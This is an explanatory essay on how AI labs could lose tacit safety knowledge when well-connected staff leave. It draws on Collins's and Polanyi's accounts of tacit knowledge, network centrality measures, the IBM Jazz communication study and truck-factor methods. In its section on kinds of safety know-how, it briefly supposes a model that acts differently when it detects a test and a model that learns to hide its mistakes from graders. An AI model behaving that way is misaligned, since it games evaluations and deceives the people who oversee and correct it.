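# Communication hubs and the loss of tacit safety knowledge when staff leave AI labs

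## Tacit knowledge, communication networks and what a lab could lose

The companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, employ researchers who test the models for dangerous abilities, train them to behave well, monitor them in use and advise on whether to release them. Some of what these researchers know is recorded in reports and code. The rest, usually called tacit knowledge, exists only in their heads and habits, and some of it may be impossible to put into words. An organisation can lose this knowledge when the people who hold it leave, and the worry is greatest where a few people take part in most of a team's communication.

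If a few well-connected researchers leave an AI lab, the lab may no longer be able to do some of its work safely. No public study has mapped who talks to whom inside such a lab, so outsiders have to infer what would be lost from other evidence. To do that, they first need to know what tacit knowledge is and what "well-connected" means.

### What people cannot write down, and what they merely have not

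The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell." His example was that most people can pick out a familiar face among a million others without knowing how they do it. The philosophical paper *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that this leaves unclear in what sense we "cannot" tell the rest. We may be unable to put everything into words at once, or some of it may be impossible to ever put into words. The difference matters to a lab because it determines whether asking a departing researcher to write things down is worthwhile.

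In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds based on why it stays unwritten: relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unwritten for no deep reason. Either someone is keeping it secret, or an expert doesn't mention it because they don't realize a colleague lacks it. Collins calls the second case "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of his book.

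Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle is to steer into a curve on the side of the lean, with a radius proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of the lean. No human rides by this formula, but a robot with much faster reactions might, so Collins counts somatic knowledge as something people could in principle make explicit.

Collective tacit knowledge, such as that needed to cycle in traffic, belongs to a community. Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book, explains this with Collins's comparison of a society to a brain. In that comparison, people's brains connect to one another much as neurones do inside one head, and the individual lives off the whole as a parasite. Collins sees no way to progress in small steps from what anyone understands now to writing collective knowledge down,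 though he allows in his reply that "some genius" may one day manage it.

So a better document would preserve relational knowledge and not much else. Even then, an expert who writes alone will leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. A newcomer who keeps asking questions is likely to learn more than the expert would write down unprompted. A handover note can't replace the practice needed for somatic skill or the continued group membership needed for collective knowledge.

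Collins insists that in real work the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* makes the more basic objection that Collins conflates knowledge with the task. If engineers build a robot that rides a bicycle, the human rider knows no more or less than before, yet on Collins's account the rider's knowledge has become less tacit. The objection seems right, and it applies to AI labs. A lab that automates a safety test may keep running it after its designer leaves, yet lose the knowledge of what the test can miss.

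*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* also questions whether a successful habit counts as knowledge when nobody understands it. The laser builders in Collins's early research, for example, copied a short electrical lead without knowing that its length mattered. Whether or not such habits count as knowledge, a departing expert could not list them.

### Four kinds of safety know-how

Safety know-how here means the knowledge needed to test, judge, train and monitor AI models so that they do not cause serious harm. The four examples below illustrate what a lab might lose, not actual losses.

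The first example is a test of whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. The score depends on the model, but also on the tester's instructions, tools, number of attempts, and patience in finding out why the model stopped halfway. A tester who is poor at drawing out the model's full abilities will underestimate them. Much of this skill is relational tacit knowledge, which could be written down in a manual. The sense that a low score looks wrong, and that another week's work would raise it, is closer to Polanyi's example of recognizing a face without being able to say how.

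Good scores can mislead too. A model may pass a safety test because the questions leaked into its training data, because the grading program has a bug, or because the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behavior. An experienced evaluator might read a few transcripts and stop trusting the score. The evaluator could probably give a reason if pressed, but that reason may not apply to the next case.

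Staff also remember which approaches failed. Suppose a team tries a new way of rewarding a model, finds that the model learns to hide its mistakes from the graders, and goes back to the old method. The code now contains only the old method, so unless someone recorded the failed attempt, only those who were present know about it, and a later team looking for an improvement may well try it again. This knowledge is almost purely relational, and a one-page record would be enough to preserve it.

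Judging whether the evidence supports a release takes tacit knowledge, as the baker's work does. Even if a lab sets thresholds in advance, it cannot easily write down how much doubt about a borderline result is too much. People learn that partly by sitting through earlier decisions with colleagues who disagreed. If the skill is collective in Collins's sense, it could survive one departure but might be lost if most of the people who sat through those decisions left.

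### A network of seven people

Social network analysis treats people as points and the contacts between them as lines, or links. A hypothetical safety group has seven members and nine links. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev run tests, Farah and Goran work on training, and Emil moves between the two activities. Ana talks regularly with Ben, Chloe, Dev and Emil. Ben also talks with Chloe, Chloe with Dev, Dev with Emil, Emil with Farah, and Farah with Goran.

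The density of a network is the share of possible links that exist. Seven people form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, so the density here is 9/21, or about 0.43. The remaining measures describe individuals, and their standard definitions come from *Centrality in Social Networks* (Freeman, 1978).

Degree is the number of links a person has. Ana has four, more than anyone else, which makes Ana the hub of this group.

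Closeness measures how few steps separate a person from everyone else. It equals the number of other people divided by the total number of steps on the shortest routes to them. Ana is one step from each of four people, two steps from Farah and three from Goran. That makes nine steps to six people, so her closeness is 6/9, or 0.67. A person with a direct link to everyone would score 1.

Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. If a pair has several equally short routes, each route counts for an equal fraction of a point. For example, Chloe can reach Emil through Ana or through Dev, so Ana and Dev get half a point each. Every route from the four testers to the two trainers runs through Emil, so Emil gets one point for each of the eight tester-trainer pairs.

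| Person | Contacts | Degree | Steps to all others | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Chloe, Dev, Emil | 4 | 9 | 0.67 | 5 |
| Ben | Ana, Chloe | 2 | 13 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Chloe | Ana, Ben, Dev | 3 | 12 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Dev | Ana, Chloe, Emil | 3 | 10 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Emil | Ana, Dev, Farah | 3 | 9 | 0.67 | 8 |
| Farah | Emil, Goran | 2 | 12 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Goran | Farah | 1 | 17 | 0.35 | 0 |

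Emil is the broker, who links groups that would otherwise have little or no contact. Emil has fewer links than Ana and the same closeness, so a manager who ranked the group by number of contacts would pick the wrong person as the bridge. In a star, where one person is linked to everyone and the others are not linked to each other, the same person ranks highest on all three measures. Freeman examined all 34 possible networks of five people and found that measures of how far one person dominates a whole network give matching results at the extremes, such as the star, but different results in between. Freeman interpreted degree as a sign of communication activity, betweenness as the potential to control what others hear, and closeness as independence from go-betweens, or as efficiency.

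Authors define these terms slightly differently. In *Communication and Personality Profiles of Global Software Developers*, the study of IBM developers that linked communication hubs to knowledge loss, Licorish and MacDonell (2015) apply density to a single person. Someone who commented on 20 of a team's 50 tasks has a density of 0.4. They also use in-degree, which counts only the links that point towards a person. Their closeness values need careful reading, because the formula gives higher values to people who are nearer to everyone else, but a footnote associates greater reachability with lower values.

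### Connectivity and coverage

A departure can damage a group's connectivity (whether the remaining people can still reach one another) without damaging its coverage (whether at least one of them still has each piece of knowledge the group needs), or the reverse.

The seven people in the example differ in their know-how. Ana and Dev can draw out a model's full abilities. Ana and Chloe can recognise a misleading result. Emil and Farah can judge whether evidence supports a release. Only Goran remembers why the group dropped a training choice.

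If Ana, the hub, leaves, surprisingly little changes. The other six can still reach one another, and only three of the fifteen pairs among them end up further apart, by one step each. Together they still hold all four kinds of know-how.

If Emil leaves, the group splits in two, with the four testers on one side and Farah and Goran on the other. Coverage is complete, since Farah can still judge a release. But Farah no longer learns from Ana and Chloe which results to distrust, and the quality of Farah's judgement depends on the evidence available.

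Goran's departure doesn't disrupt anyone's communication. Goran had one contact and the lowest or joint-lowest score on every measure in the table. But the group no longer knows why the training choice was dropped, and it may not notice until it repeats the mistake.

In *The Key Player Problem*, Borgatti proposes measuring damage to connectivity as the share of remaining pairs who can no longer reach each other. That share is 0 if either Ana or Goran leaves, and 8/15, or 0.53, if Emil does. The usual measures do worse in Borgatti's own example. The network stays connected without the person who scores highest on every measure considered, including betweenness, but removing someone less central breaks it into five pieces.

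Borgatti also shows that the effect of losing several people is not the sum of the effects of losing each. In the group of seven, either Ana or Dev could leave alone without breaking anything. If both go, Ben and Chloe lose touch with everyone else, six of the ten remaining pairs of people can no longer reach each other, and nobody left can draw out a model's full abilities. This matters for the question about "a few" researchers because people who work closely together may well leave together.

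Software engineers commonly measure coverage by the truck factor, or bus factor, which is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, compute it from the history of a project's code. Their program identifies which developers know each file well enough to maintain it, then removes the developer with the most files, then the next, and stops when those who remain cover less than half the files. Of 133 popular projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, 65% had a truck factor of one or two. These estimates are a rough guide, because only 53% of the valid answers were positive or partly positive when Avelino and colleagues asked developers about them.

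The cut-off at half also suits code better than safety. Under that rule, the group of seven has a truck factor of four, because at least four people must leave before the group has fewer than half of its four kinds of know-how. But the group loses one kind completely if Goran alone leaves, so if a lab needs all four to release a model safely, its truck factor is one.

*Bus Factor In Practice* (2022), which drew on interviews with engineers and a survey of 269 engineers, also warns that a count based on code changes can overlook a senior engineer who knows the project best. It suggests adding records of communication and code review. Messages help to find such people, but they don't show how much knowledge the group would lose if those people left. If an engineer called Ana is in every conversation, she may be the only one who knows the answers, and the group could lose them when she leaves,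 or she may have spent years sharing them, so that half the group now knows them too. A map of contacts looks the same in both cases, so someone has to find out what the others can do without her.

### What goes when a person goes

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Strategies for Preventing a Knowledge-Loss Crisis* notes that employees leave with what they know and whom they know. It recommends that companies watch three roles, all found among the seven: the central connector, whom others regularly ask for help (Ana); the broker between subgroups (Emil); and the peripheral player with valuable niche expertise (Goran).

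*Coping with the Sudden Loss of an Indispensable Employee* comes close to measuring such a loss directly. It studied a small manufacturing firm where an employee whom the firm regarded as indispensable fell ill, and compared the knowledge flowing to and from that employee with the flow to and from the replacement. The indispensable employee had passed more knowledge to co-workers, both explicit and tacit, than the replacement did. The replacement received slightly more tacit knowledge from co-workers than the indispensable employee had. This may mean that co-workers already held part of what the replacement needed, so some of the knowledge had stayed in the firm. But the study covers only one firm and one pair of people, which is too small a sample to rely on.

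Knowing who knows what is separate from the know-how itself. Psychologists call a group's shared knowledge of who knows what its transactive memory. Suppose Dev knows how to get the most out of a model in a test, but only Ana knew that Dev could do it. After Ana leaves, Dev still has the skill, but nobody knows to ask for it. *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (Baumann and Bonner, 2013) reports that groups in which every member knows who is expert at what discuss information more thoroughly, weigh it better and generally perform better than groups without that awareness. A lab can write down much of this knowledge, and a list of names and topics takes little effort to make. But the list goes out of date with every new project, and it doesn't show how far to trust a person's judgement.

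Emil's successor inherits Emil's job description but has to build new contacts. A newcomer can read that Farah is the person to ask about training and still not get a frank answer from Farah for months.

A departure can also remove a person who was willing to object, which is different from a loss of knowledge. A lab could keep every test script, every expert and every line of communication, and still lose the one colleague who would say in a release meeting that the evidence was too weak. A replacement with identical skills may lack the standing or inclination to say it. Neither a contact map nor a truck factor would show this loss, and better documentation would not repair it.

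### Lost to a lab, or lost to the world

People who leave a lab usually keep working elsewhere. If Ana moves to a rival company, a university or a government testing body, the first lab loses Ana's skill at testing models, but it is still available to the field. If Ana then teaches that skill to people who had no other way to learn it, coverage across the field may improve even as the first lab's coverage gets worse.

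How much of their knowledge people can use after leaving a lab depends on the kind of knowledge. A general feel for when a test result is misleading should be useful anywhere. Goran's memory of a dropped training choice concerns one company's methods, and he may owe that company confidentiality, so the lab could lose the knowledge without anyone else gaining it. Collective knowledge transfers worst if people leave one at a time, because each knows only part of a practice that depended on the others. If several colleagues leave and found a new organisation together, more of it may survive there than in the lab they left. When people leave because of illness, retirement or a change of career, both the lab and the rest of the world may lose the knowledge.

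When staff move between employers, one lab's gain does not necessarily offset another's loss. The lab that lost Ana still has its models and goes on training new ones. If its remaining staff can no longer tell a weak model from a weak test, someone elsewhere who can is little help unless that person has access to the model and the lab is willing to listen.

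## The IBM study that linked communication hubs to knowledge loss

Earlier researchers had found that a few people do most of the talking in software teams. Licorish and MacDonell asked whether these people also spread knowledge through the team and whether they have distinctive personalities. They did not set out to study departures, but their answer to the first question led them to warn about knowledge loss.

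### Ten teams and their comments

Jazz is an IBM platform for developing software, and IBM teams in the United States, Canada and Europe used it to build Jazz itself. Nobody could change its code without first creating a task, such as a bug to fix, a document to write or a feature to add. People discussed tasks in comments under each one, and Jazz logged who created, changed and resolved each one. IBM gave researchers a copy of these records for one release. Licorish and MacDonell (2013) report in *The True Role of Active Communicators* that they extracted 36,672 resolved tasks from 2005 to 2008, with 116,020 comments, from the workspaces of 94 teams.

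The 2015 study uses ten of the 94 teams. Licorish and MacDonell picked them for variety rather than at random. The smallest team had 16 members and the largest 90, and their projects lasted from 59 to 1,014 days. Together, the ten teams worked on 1,201 tasks and posted 5,563 messages. Their membership lists total 394 names, but many people belonged to several teams, so the study covers 146 people. Licorish and MacDonell considered the ten teams representative, partly because they stopped seeing new patterns after the third team.

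These networks link people to tasks. A person who comments on a task has one link to it, no matter how many comments they post. Two people are connected if they have commented on the same task or if a chain of shared tasks joins them. In the study, a person's in-degree is the number of tasks they commented on, and their density is that number as a share of the team's tasks.

### The Top Members

Licorish and MacDonell wanted to compare the most active communicators, whom they called Top Members, with everyone else. They first selected people who had commented on at least a third of their team's tasks. Only fourteen qualified, too few for the planned analysis, so they relaxed the rule and took the top two commenters in every team. Fifteen people filled the twenty places, because five of them ranked in the top two of two teams. Of the fifteen, eight were programmers, five were team leaders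 and two were project managers.

Some people who qualified as Top Members under the relaxed rule were not especially dominant. In P8, a project-management team of 90, no one had commented on as many as a third of the tasks, and the second of its two Top Members had commented on only 16%.

On average, Top Members had a density of 0.48, compared with 0.07 for their teams as a whole. The fifteen Top Members made up about a tenth of the people in the study and wrote 2,567 of the messages, or 46%. They also initiated over 41% of the tasks, made over 69% of the changes to tasks and resolved nearly 75%. These last three figures are averages of the percentages for ten teams. The 2013 paper gives each team's results, which vary widely, and the table combines some of them with the 2015 figures on commenting.

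| Team | Type of work | People | Tasks | Top two's share of all person-task links | Tasks initiated by Top Members | Tasks resolved by Top Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | User interface | 33 | 54 | 51% | 44% | 80% |
| P3 | Documentation | 29 | 30 | 32% | 27% | 20% |
| P6 | Middleware | 25 | 111 | 62% | 66% | 97% |
| P8 | Project management | 90 | 210 | 25% | 29% | 64% |
| P9 | Middleware | 19 | 50 | 45% | 60% | 98% |

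Team P1 illustrates how the density figures work. Its most active member, identified in the records only as 4661, commented on 46 of the 54 tasks, a density of 46/54, or 0.85. Those 46 links were 32.6% of the team's total, so the team had about 46/0.326 = 141 links. That averages 4.3 tasks for each of the 33 members, a density of 0.08. The second Top Member commented on 26 tasks. Without these two, the other 31 members have 141 − 46 − 26 = 69 links, an average of 2.2 tasks each and a density of 0.04.

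So the team average that Licorish and MacDonell used for comparison includes the Top Members. Excluding them from all ten teams lowers the mean from 0.07 to about 0.04. Licorish and MacDonell wrote that Top Members communicated on nearly seven times as many tasks as their teammates, but the ratio is about twelve if "teammates" means only the other people in the team.

However, Licorish and MacDonell chose the Top Members because they commented on the most tasks, and then tested whether these members commented on more tasks than average. Some gap was bound to appear, because every team has two people who comment the most, even if everybody comments about equally. The size of the gap is informative, but its high statistical significance (p < 0.001) is unsurprising and adds almost nothing.

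The figures on task work are better evidence, since nobody was chosen for having resolved tasks. But they are still not independent of commenting, because people have a reason to comment on tasks they are working on. They may also reflect how IBM organised its teams, as Licorish and MacDonell acknowledged in a later paper. For example, a team leader might close tasks that other people had done. Among the Top Members, those who talked more did not clearly work more. In the 2013 paper, the correlation between messages and task changes was only 0.13 and was not significant (p = 0.42).

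### A puzzling result on closeness

Licorish and MacDonell found no significant difference in closeness between Top Members and their teams (p = 0.404). If Top Members held their teams together, they should have been closer to everyone else in the network. Licorish and MacDonell took the result as a sign that everyone in the Jazz teams was easy to reach, whether or not they commented much.

This result is weak evidence. With only twenty Top Member scores to compare, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The scores are also strange. By the paper's formula, which is the standard one, a closeness of 0.01 means that a person is on average about 100 steps from everyone and everything else in the network. That is impossible in P1, which had only 33 people and 54 tasks, yet 0.01 is the published score for person 4661, who had direct links to 46 of those tasks.

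The most likely explanation is that the published scores leave out one step of the formula, multiplying by the number of other points in the network. Suppose every colleague in P1 shared at least one task with person 4661. Then the 46 tasks are one step away, the 32 colleagues two steps and the other 8 tasks three steps, for a total of 46 + 64 + 24 = 134 steps. With 86 other points in the network, the full formula gives 86/134, or 0.64. Without the multiplication it gives 1/134, which rounds to the published 0.01. Scores calculated this way shrink as a network grows, so they are a poor basis for comparing teams of different sizes or for concluding that everyone was easy to reach.

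### Taking two people out

Licorish and MacDonell also checked the point visually by deleting every link belonging to one team's two Top Members and looking at the network that remained. The two members' identification numbers show that the team was P6, which had 25 members and 111 tasks.

With the two Top Members gone, nearly a third of the tasks had no commenter left. The network still seemed to stay connected, because the remaining people were linked through the tasks they shared. Licorish and MacDonell described it as "highly connected".

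They worried that the team might lose tacit knowledge about the tasks that only Top Members had discussed if those members left. But the same picture also reassured them, because the links among everyone else suggested that a good deal of knowledge would stay. Both can be true, because the remaining members could be well connected without having discussed every task.

The reassuring half of the result is weaker than it looks, because "highly connected" can describe only part of the remaining team. The paper doesn't report how many people could still reach one another, but its other figures limit the number. P6 had about 230 links, and deleting the two Top Members removed 143 of them, leaving 87. The other 23 people and the roughly 75 tasks that still had a commenter make 98 points, and joining them into a single network would take at least 97 links. With only 87, the network must have been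 in at least 11 separate pieces, each containing at least one person, so the largest piece held no more than about 13 of the 23 people. Some of the others may never have commented on anything, in which case they were cut off before the deletion as well.

P6 was also one of the two teams with the most concentrated commenting. Its Top Members held 62% of the links, compared with 25% in P8. Licorish and MacDonell called P6's network typical and saw dense activity around a few people in all ten teams. But the share of tasks left without a commenter would probably have been lower in most of the other teams.

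A larger uncertainty is the removal test's assumption that anyone who commented on a task knows it. The Top Members of P6 resolved 97% of the team's 111 tasks. If only the person who resolved a task understood the solution, the Top Members' departure would leave all but about three tasks uncovered. If colleagues could learn what they needed by reading the old comments, it would leave hardly any uncovered. The estimate of nearly a third lies between these extremes, and the study doesn't show that it is closer to the truth than either of them.

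These tasks were also all finished, because Licorish and MacDonell extracted only resolved ones. Losing everyone who discussed an old bug harms a team only if the bug comes back or someone has to change that part of the program. The study didn't track how often that happened.

Most importantly, nobody in the study left. Deleting a person's past comments is a reasonable way to find tasks that depend on that person, but it can't show how a team would respond to a real departure. P6 might have had months of notice and handed over the work. Or the remaining members might have found that they had relied on the two Top Members even for tasks they had discussed themselves.

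### Does a comment show that someone knows something?

Licorish and MacDonell treated people who comment on the same task as "equally aware of the specific task's knowledge", and assumed that these people could carry that knowledge to their next task. The comments they counted range from one word, such as "thanks", to 1,055 words, and a comment of any length is enough to create a link.

There is some evidence from one team, P1, that the Top Members, who commented on the most tasks, used their comments to pass on information and not just thanks. For the 2013 paper, Licorish and MacDonell and two trained coders sorted all 460 of P1's messages into categories, sentence by sentence. The team's two Top Members shared information 273 times, compared with 198 times for the other 31 members combined. They gave 76 instructions, while the others gave 12. They offered guidance and suggestions 51 times,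 about as often as the others, who did so 52 times.

Much of this information may have been routine, though. *Exploring software developers' work practices* (2021), a later study of the Jazz records, applied similar categories to the comments on 250 randomly chosen tasks. About 46% of the 4,136 coded statements shared information, 11% offered guidance and 5% answered a question. The 2013 paper's example of sharing information is a note that someone had successfully integrated a change the evening before. A colleague may need to know that, but would learn little from it about how to do the work. Licorish and MacDonell suggested that such messages may matter less to a project than questions, answers and ideas.

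For the 2015 study they added a test based on word counts. Top Members used more work-related words, such as "feedback" and "goal", which Licorish and MacDonell read as a sign of a drive to share expertise. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013) but tiny. A randomly chosen message by a Top Member would rank higher for work-related words than a randomly chosen message by someone else only about 52% of the time. The test also seems to be poor evidence about sharing expertise, since people can talk about goals and meetings without teaching anyone anything.

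A more basic problem with using comments to measure tacit knowledge is that they are written down and stay in Jazz after their author leaves. Whatever a Top Member explained in a comment is therefore not tacit and will not be lost. The records can't show what Top Members knew but never wrote down, so to infer a loss of tacit knowledge from the comments, one has to assume that people who discuss a task know more about it than they write.

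That assumption is sensible, because a programmer who explains in three lines why a fix will fail could usually say a lot more if asked, and much of it would be what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. But it remains an assumption, because Licorish and MacDonell didn't interview the developers or test what anyone knew.

The records also leave out private conversations. Connor, Finlay and Pears (2014), in *Mining developer communication data streams*, used the same repository and noted that it doesn't capture email, online chat or face-to-face meetings. Another study of the Jazz teams, *Exploring the links between software development task type, team attitudes and task completion performance* (2021), acknowledges that developers may well have had conversations outside the system that the researchers couldn't access. Licorish and MacDonell answer that the teams were spread over two continents,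 so people had to post their decisions where colleagues elsewhere could see them.

The comments therefore probably include most of the important decisions. They may capture less of the tacit knowledge, which people often pass on by working side by side. If two programmers in the same office solved a problem together and only one wrote the comment, the removal test would count the task as lost when that person left, even though the other still understood it. The study could also miss the loss of an expert whom colleagues consulted by phone, because that person would hardly appear in the network.

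### How people became hubs

The 2015 study pools all of a project's comments, so it can't show how some people came to dominate. Personality explains little of their dominance. Licorish and MacDonell estimated personality traits from the words people used and found that Top Members scored higher than others on openness to experience, which is associated with insight and interest in new ideas. But no trait was significantly correlated with density, in-degree or closeness.

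Licorish and MacDonell (2014), in *Understanding the attitudes, knowledge sharing behaviors and task performance of core developers*, had already looked at how the same fifteen people behaved over time. They divided each project into four equal periods and compared the core developers' messages and task changes in each. For three of the teams, they also coded the content of the core developers' messages, which totaled 709 from six people.

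Licorish and MacDonell concluded that the six core developers communicated a lot because they were doing much of the work and their teams needed things from them. Nobody had appointed most of them to coordinate anything. In periods when the six made more changes to tasks, they also shared more information (a correlation of 0.79) and answered more questions (0.69). From the start they used many words associated with insight, such as "think" and "consider", and over time they became central to their teams' knowledge. The researchers thought that colleagues may have come to rely on the core developers more as they answered more questions, which in turn brought them more questions.

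The evidence for this explanation is thin, though the explanation is plausible. Each correlation rests on twelve observations, one for each period in each of three teams. The core developers' expressions of thanks rose with their task changes as strongly as their sharing of information did (0.79), which suggests that busy periods may simply have produced more messages of many kinds. The teams also differed greatly in how much their core developers wrote, so part of the correlation may come from comparing a busy team with a quiet one. Licorish and MacDonell said they would have liked to interview the developers about their motives but couldn't.

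The timing is also less striking than the 60% of their knowledge that the six contributed in the two middle periods might suggest, because those periods cover half of each project and an even spread would have given 50%. Across all ten teams, the core developers spread their messages almost evenly, sending between 22% and 27% in each period. Licorish also concluded, in the 2013 doctoral thesis *Collaboration Patterns of Successful Globally Distributed Agile Software Teams*, that the communication patterns a team forms early last throughout the project.

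If people do become hubs through the tasks they take on, a manager might spread both the conversation and the knowledge by giving some of those tasks to other people. If instead they become hubs because they already know more than their colleagues, colleagues may keep bringing them questions, whoever officially has the task. The 2014 paper mentions earlier research in which certain people worked their way to the centre of a team's activity even though its task assignments were fixed.

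### The proposal to assign tasks differently

Licorish's thesis advised project managers to consider assigning tasks in ways that increase "knowledge redundancy", meaning that more than one person knows the same thing, to reduce dependence on core developers. The 2015 paper repeats this advice and connects it to departures. Agile teams, which work in short cycles and rely more on conversation than on documents, are especially vulnerable when a key person leaves suddenly. Licorish and MacDonell argued that the risk is even greater when a team is spread across several countries, because its members have few chances to learn from one another informally.

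The researchers say in their abstract that assigning tasks to promote highly connected communication networks "may mitigate" the loss of tacit knowledge in global software teams. The caution is warranted because they changed nobody's tasks, and they couldn't tell whether the overlap they saw in the Jazz teams was IBM's policy or the developers' own arrangement. They also had no unsuccessful teams for comparison. They counted all ten as successful because more than 30,000 companies used the tools, so the study can't show whether teams with more overlap did better than teams with less.

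In the abstract, Licorish and MacDonell also recommend highly connected networks, which is slightly different from what the removal test suggests. By their own account, P6 was already highly connected, yet nearly a third of its tasks depended on two people. Connecting the other members more closely would not have helped with those tasks unless somebody else had also worked on them. The redundancy they recommend later in the paper is closer to what the team lacked.

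To be of real use after the Top Members left, a second person would probably have had to do part of the work on each of P6's 35 or so exposed tasks. Adding one commenter to each task would have nominally closed the gap with only about 35 links on top of the existing 230, but it is easy to comment without learning much. Sharing the work would have taken much more time than commenting, and it might also have slowed down the two people who were resolving nearly everything.

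The study gives no figures for these costs or for how much knowledge the extra people would have gained. Licorish and MacDonell wrote that questions remain about how well such a strategy would work and asked other researchers to study it.

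## Records from other software projects and what followed when core developers left

All ten IBM teams relied on a few people for much of their communication, but those teams belonged to one company and worked on one product. Communication varied more across the 120 open-source projects in *The Social Structure of Free and Open Source Software Development* (2005), for which Crowston and Howison mapped who replied to whom about bugs. Some projects centred on a single developer, while in others developers and users talked among themselves with no clear centre. Small projects tended to be more centralised, perhaps because one person can answer every question in a team of five but not in a team of a hundred.

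Sowe and colleagues found no dominant individual in their study of knowledge sharing on the mailing lists of Debian, a volunteer-maintained version of the Linux operating system. This fits the pattern, since Debian is very large. The finding doesn't rule out dependence on a small group, because fifty people can write most of the messages without any one of them standing out.

A much bigger sample suggests that such groups are normal. In *Communication and Code Dependency Effects on Software Code Quality*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) built two networks for each of 1,037 GitHub projects, one showing who had changed whose code and the other who had commented on whose bug reports and requests. In almost all the projects, fewer than a fifth of the people accounted for at least 80% of the activity. Majumder and colleagues called these people "heroes".

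Percentages like these make open-source projects look more fragile than they are. Many people report one bug and never come back, so regulars are bound to be a small share of participants. In a project with 500 participants, a fifth is still 100 people. In IBM's team P1, by contrast, two people out of 33 held half of all the links.

The research as a whole has much the same limits as the IBM study. *A systematic mapping study of developer social network research* (Herbold, Amirfallah and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 255 studies of this kind. Of these, 70% covered fewer than 11 projects and 79% used a single source of data, such as a mailing list or a bug tracker.

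### An attempt to measure tacit knowledge directly

Busch and Richards (2004), in *Acquisition of Articulable Tacit Knowledge*, tried to find out what people knew as well as whom they met. They surveyed 128 people in three information technology organisations, one small, one medium and one large. Each person read 16 workplace scenarios and rated possible responses. In one scenario, a junior analyst believes that the network manager is about to install the wrong kind of network. Participants rated how ethical and how realistic it would be for the analyst to offer the manager personal contacts among suppliers.

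The survey also asked people to name the experts among their colleagues. On some questions, the experts answered significantly differently from the novices. For example, experts were more willing to say they had taken on too much and less likely to pass a problem to someone else. Busch and Richards found other people who answered like experts even though their colleagues hadn't named them. A lab that relied on reputation to decide whose knowledge to preserve would miss these people.

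Busch and Richards then mapped who met whom, how often and how formally they met, and how important the meetings were. Tacit knowledge seemed to flow from experts to novices most easily in the small organisation, and the bottlenecks were mainly in the largest organisation. The most favourable pattern was a single close-knit group whose members all met daily, mostly informally, and used little electronic communication.

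This is compatible with Crowston and Howison's finding that larger projects are less centralised, because a large organisation can have bottlenecks without a dominant person. If it consists of many separate groups, each group may depend on one broker to reach an expert elsewhere, as the testers in the seven-person example depended on Emil.

The evidence is thin, however. The study included only one large organisation, so something other than size could have caused the bottlenecks. The scenarios tested know-how about managing oneself, one's colleagues and one's career, which may spread differently from technical skill. Busch and Richards also used meetings to infer how knowledge flowed, and they acknowledged that they could not prove it without reading minds.

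### What teams gain from hubs

*The Impact of Communication Structure on New Product Development Outcomes* (Cataldo and Ehrlich, 2012) compared hierarchical teams, where communication is centralised, with "small-world" teams, where people talk mostly within close groups but a few links between the groups keep everyone within easy reach. The hierarchical teams finished more tasks, while the small-world teams delivered higher quality. If communication structure caused these differences, a manager who spread communication more widely might lose some speed and gain some quality.

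Majumder and colleagues found that people at the centre of a project also introduced fewer bugs. They calculated the share of each developer's commits (saved changes to the code) that had introduced a bug someone later fixed, then grouped developers by how much they had coded and how much they had discussed. The table gives the median share for each group.

| | Much discussion | Some discussion | Little discussion |
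|---|---|---|---|
| Much code | 42% | 46% | 48% |
| Some code | 38% | 46% | 52% |
| Little code | 30% | 38% | 67% |

Among people who wrote little code, those who discussed a lot did far better than those who discussed little. Among the heaviest coders, the difference was so small that Majumder and colleagues gave all three groups the same rank. They suggested that projects might reduce bugs by centralising communication, nearly the opposite of what Licorish and MacDonell recommended for protecting knowledge.

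The table can't support that suggestion. People who discuss a project at length probably already know it well, and making someone else a hub would not give them the same knowledge. The 67% figure may also be partly due to small commit counts, because a developer with a single commit can only score 0% or 100%. Majumder and colleagues also noted that some projects have official maintainers who comment on almost everything as part of their job.

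The results suggest that a team may lose more than spare capacity when a hub leaves. The people in the group with the fewest bugs talked a lot and wrote little code. Researchers usually calculate a truck factor from code alone, so such people barely affect it.

### How to calculate a truck factor

The method that Avelino and colleagues published in 2016 is the one that later studies of departures use. The program first discards code that came from other projects and merges accounts that seem to belong to the same person. It then scores how well each developer knows each file:

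score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer has made to it, and AC is the number of changes other people have made. The weights come from earlier experiments. Creating a file adds as much to the score as nearly seven later changes. Other people's changes lower the score, but each one lowers it by less than the one before.

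Suppose Hana created a file and later changed it four times, Ivo changed it ten times and Jun changed it twice. Ivo and Jun made 12 changes between them, so Hana scores 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.656 − 0.321 × ln 13, or 4.22. Ivo scores 4.31 and Jun 2.75. To count as an author, a developer must score at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file. Only Hana and Ivo qualify.

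The program repeats this for every file. Suppose the project has nine files. Hana is an author of files 1 to 5, Ivo of files 4 to 7 and Jun of files 7 to 9. The table shows the removals, which stop once fewer than half the files are covered.

| Developer removed | Files with no author left | Files still covered |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 9 of 9 |
| Hana | 1, 2, 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Then Ivo | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 of 9 |

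The project has a truck factor of two. Always removing the person with the most files is a shortcut that in some projects misses a smaller group whose departure would do as much damage. It gives the right answer here because no single departure would leave fewer than half the files covered.

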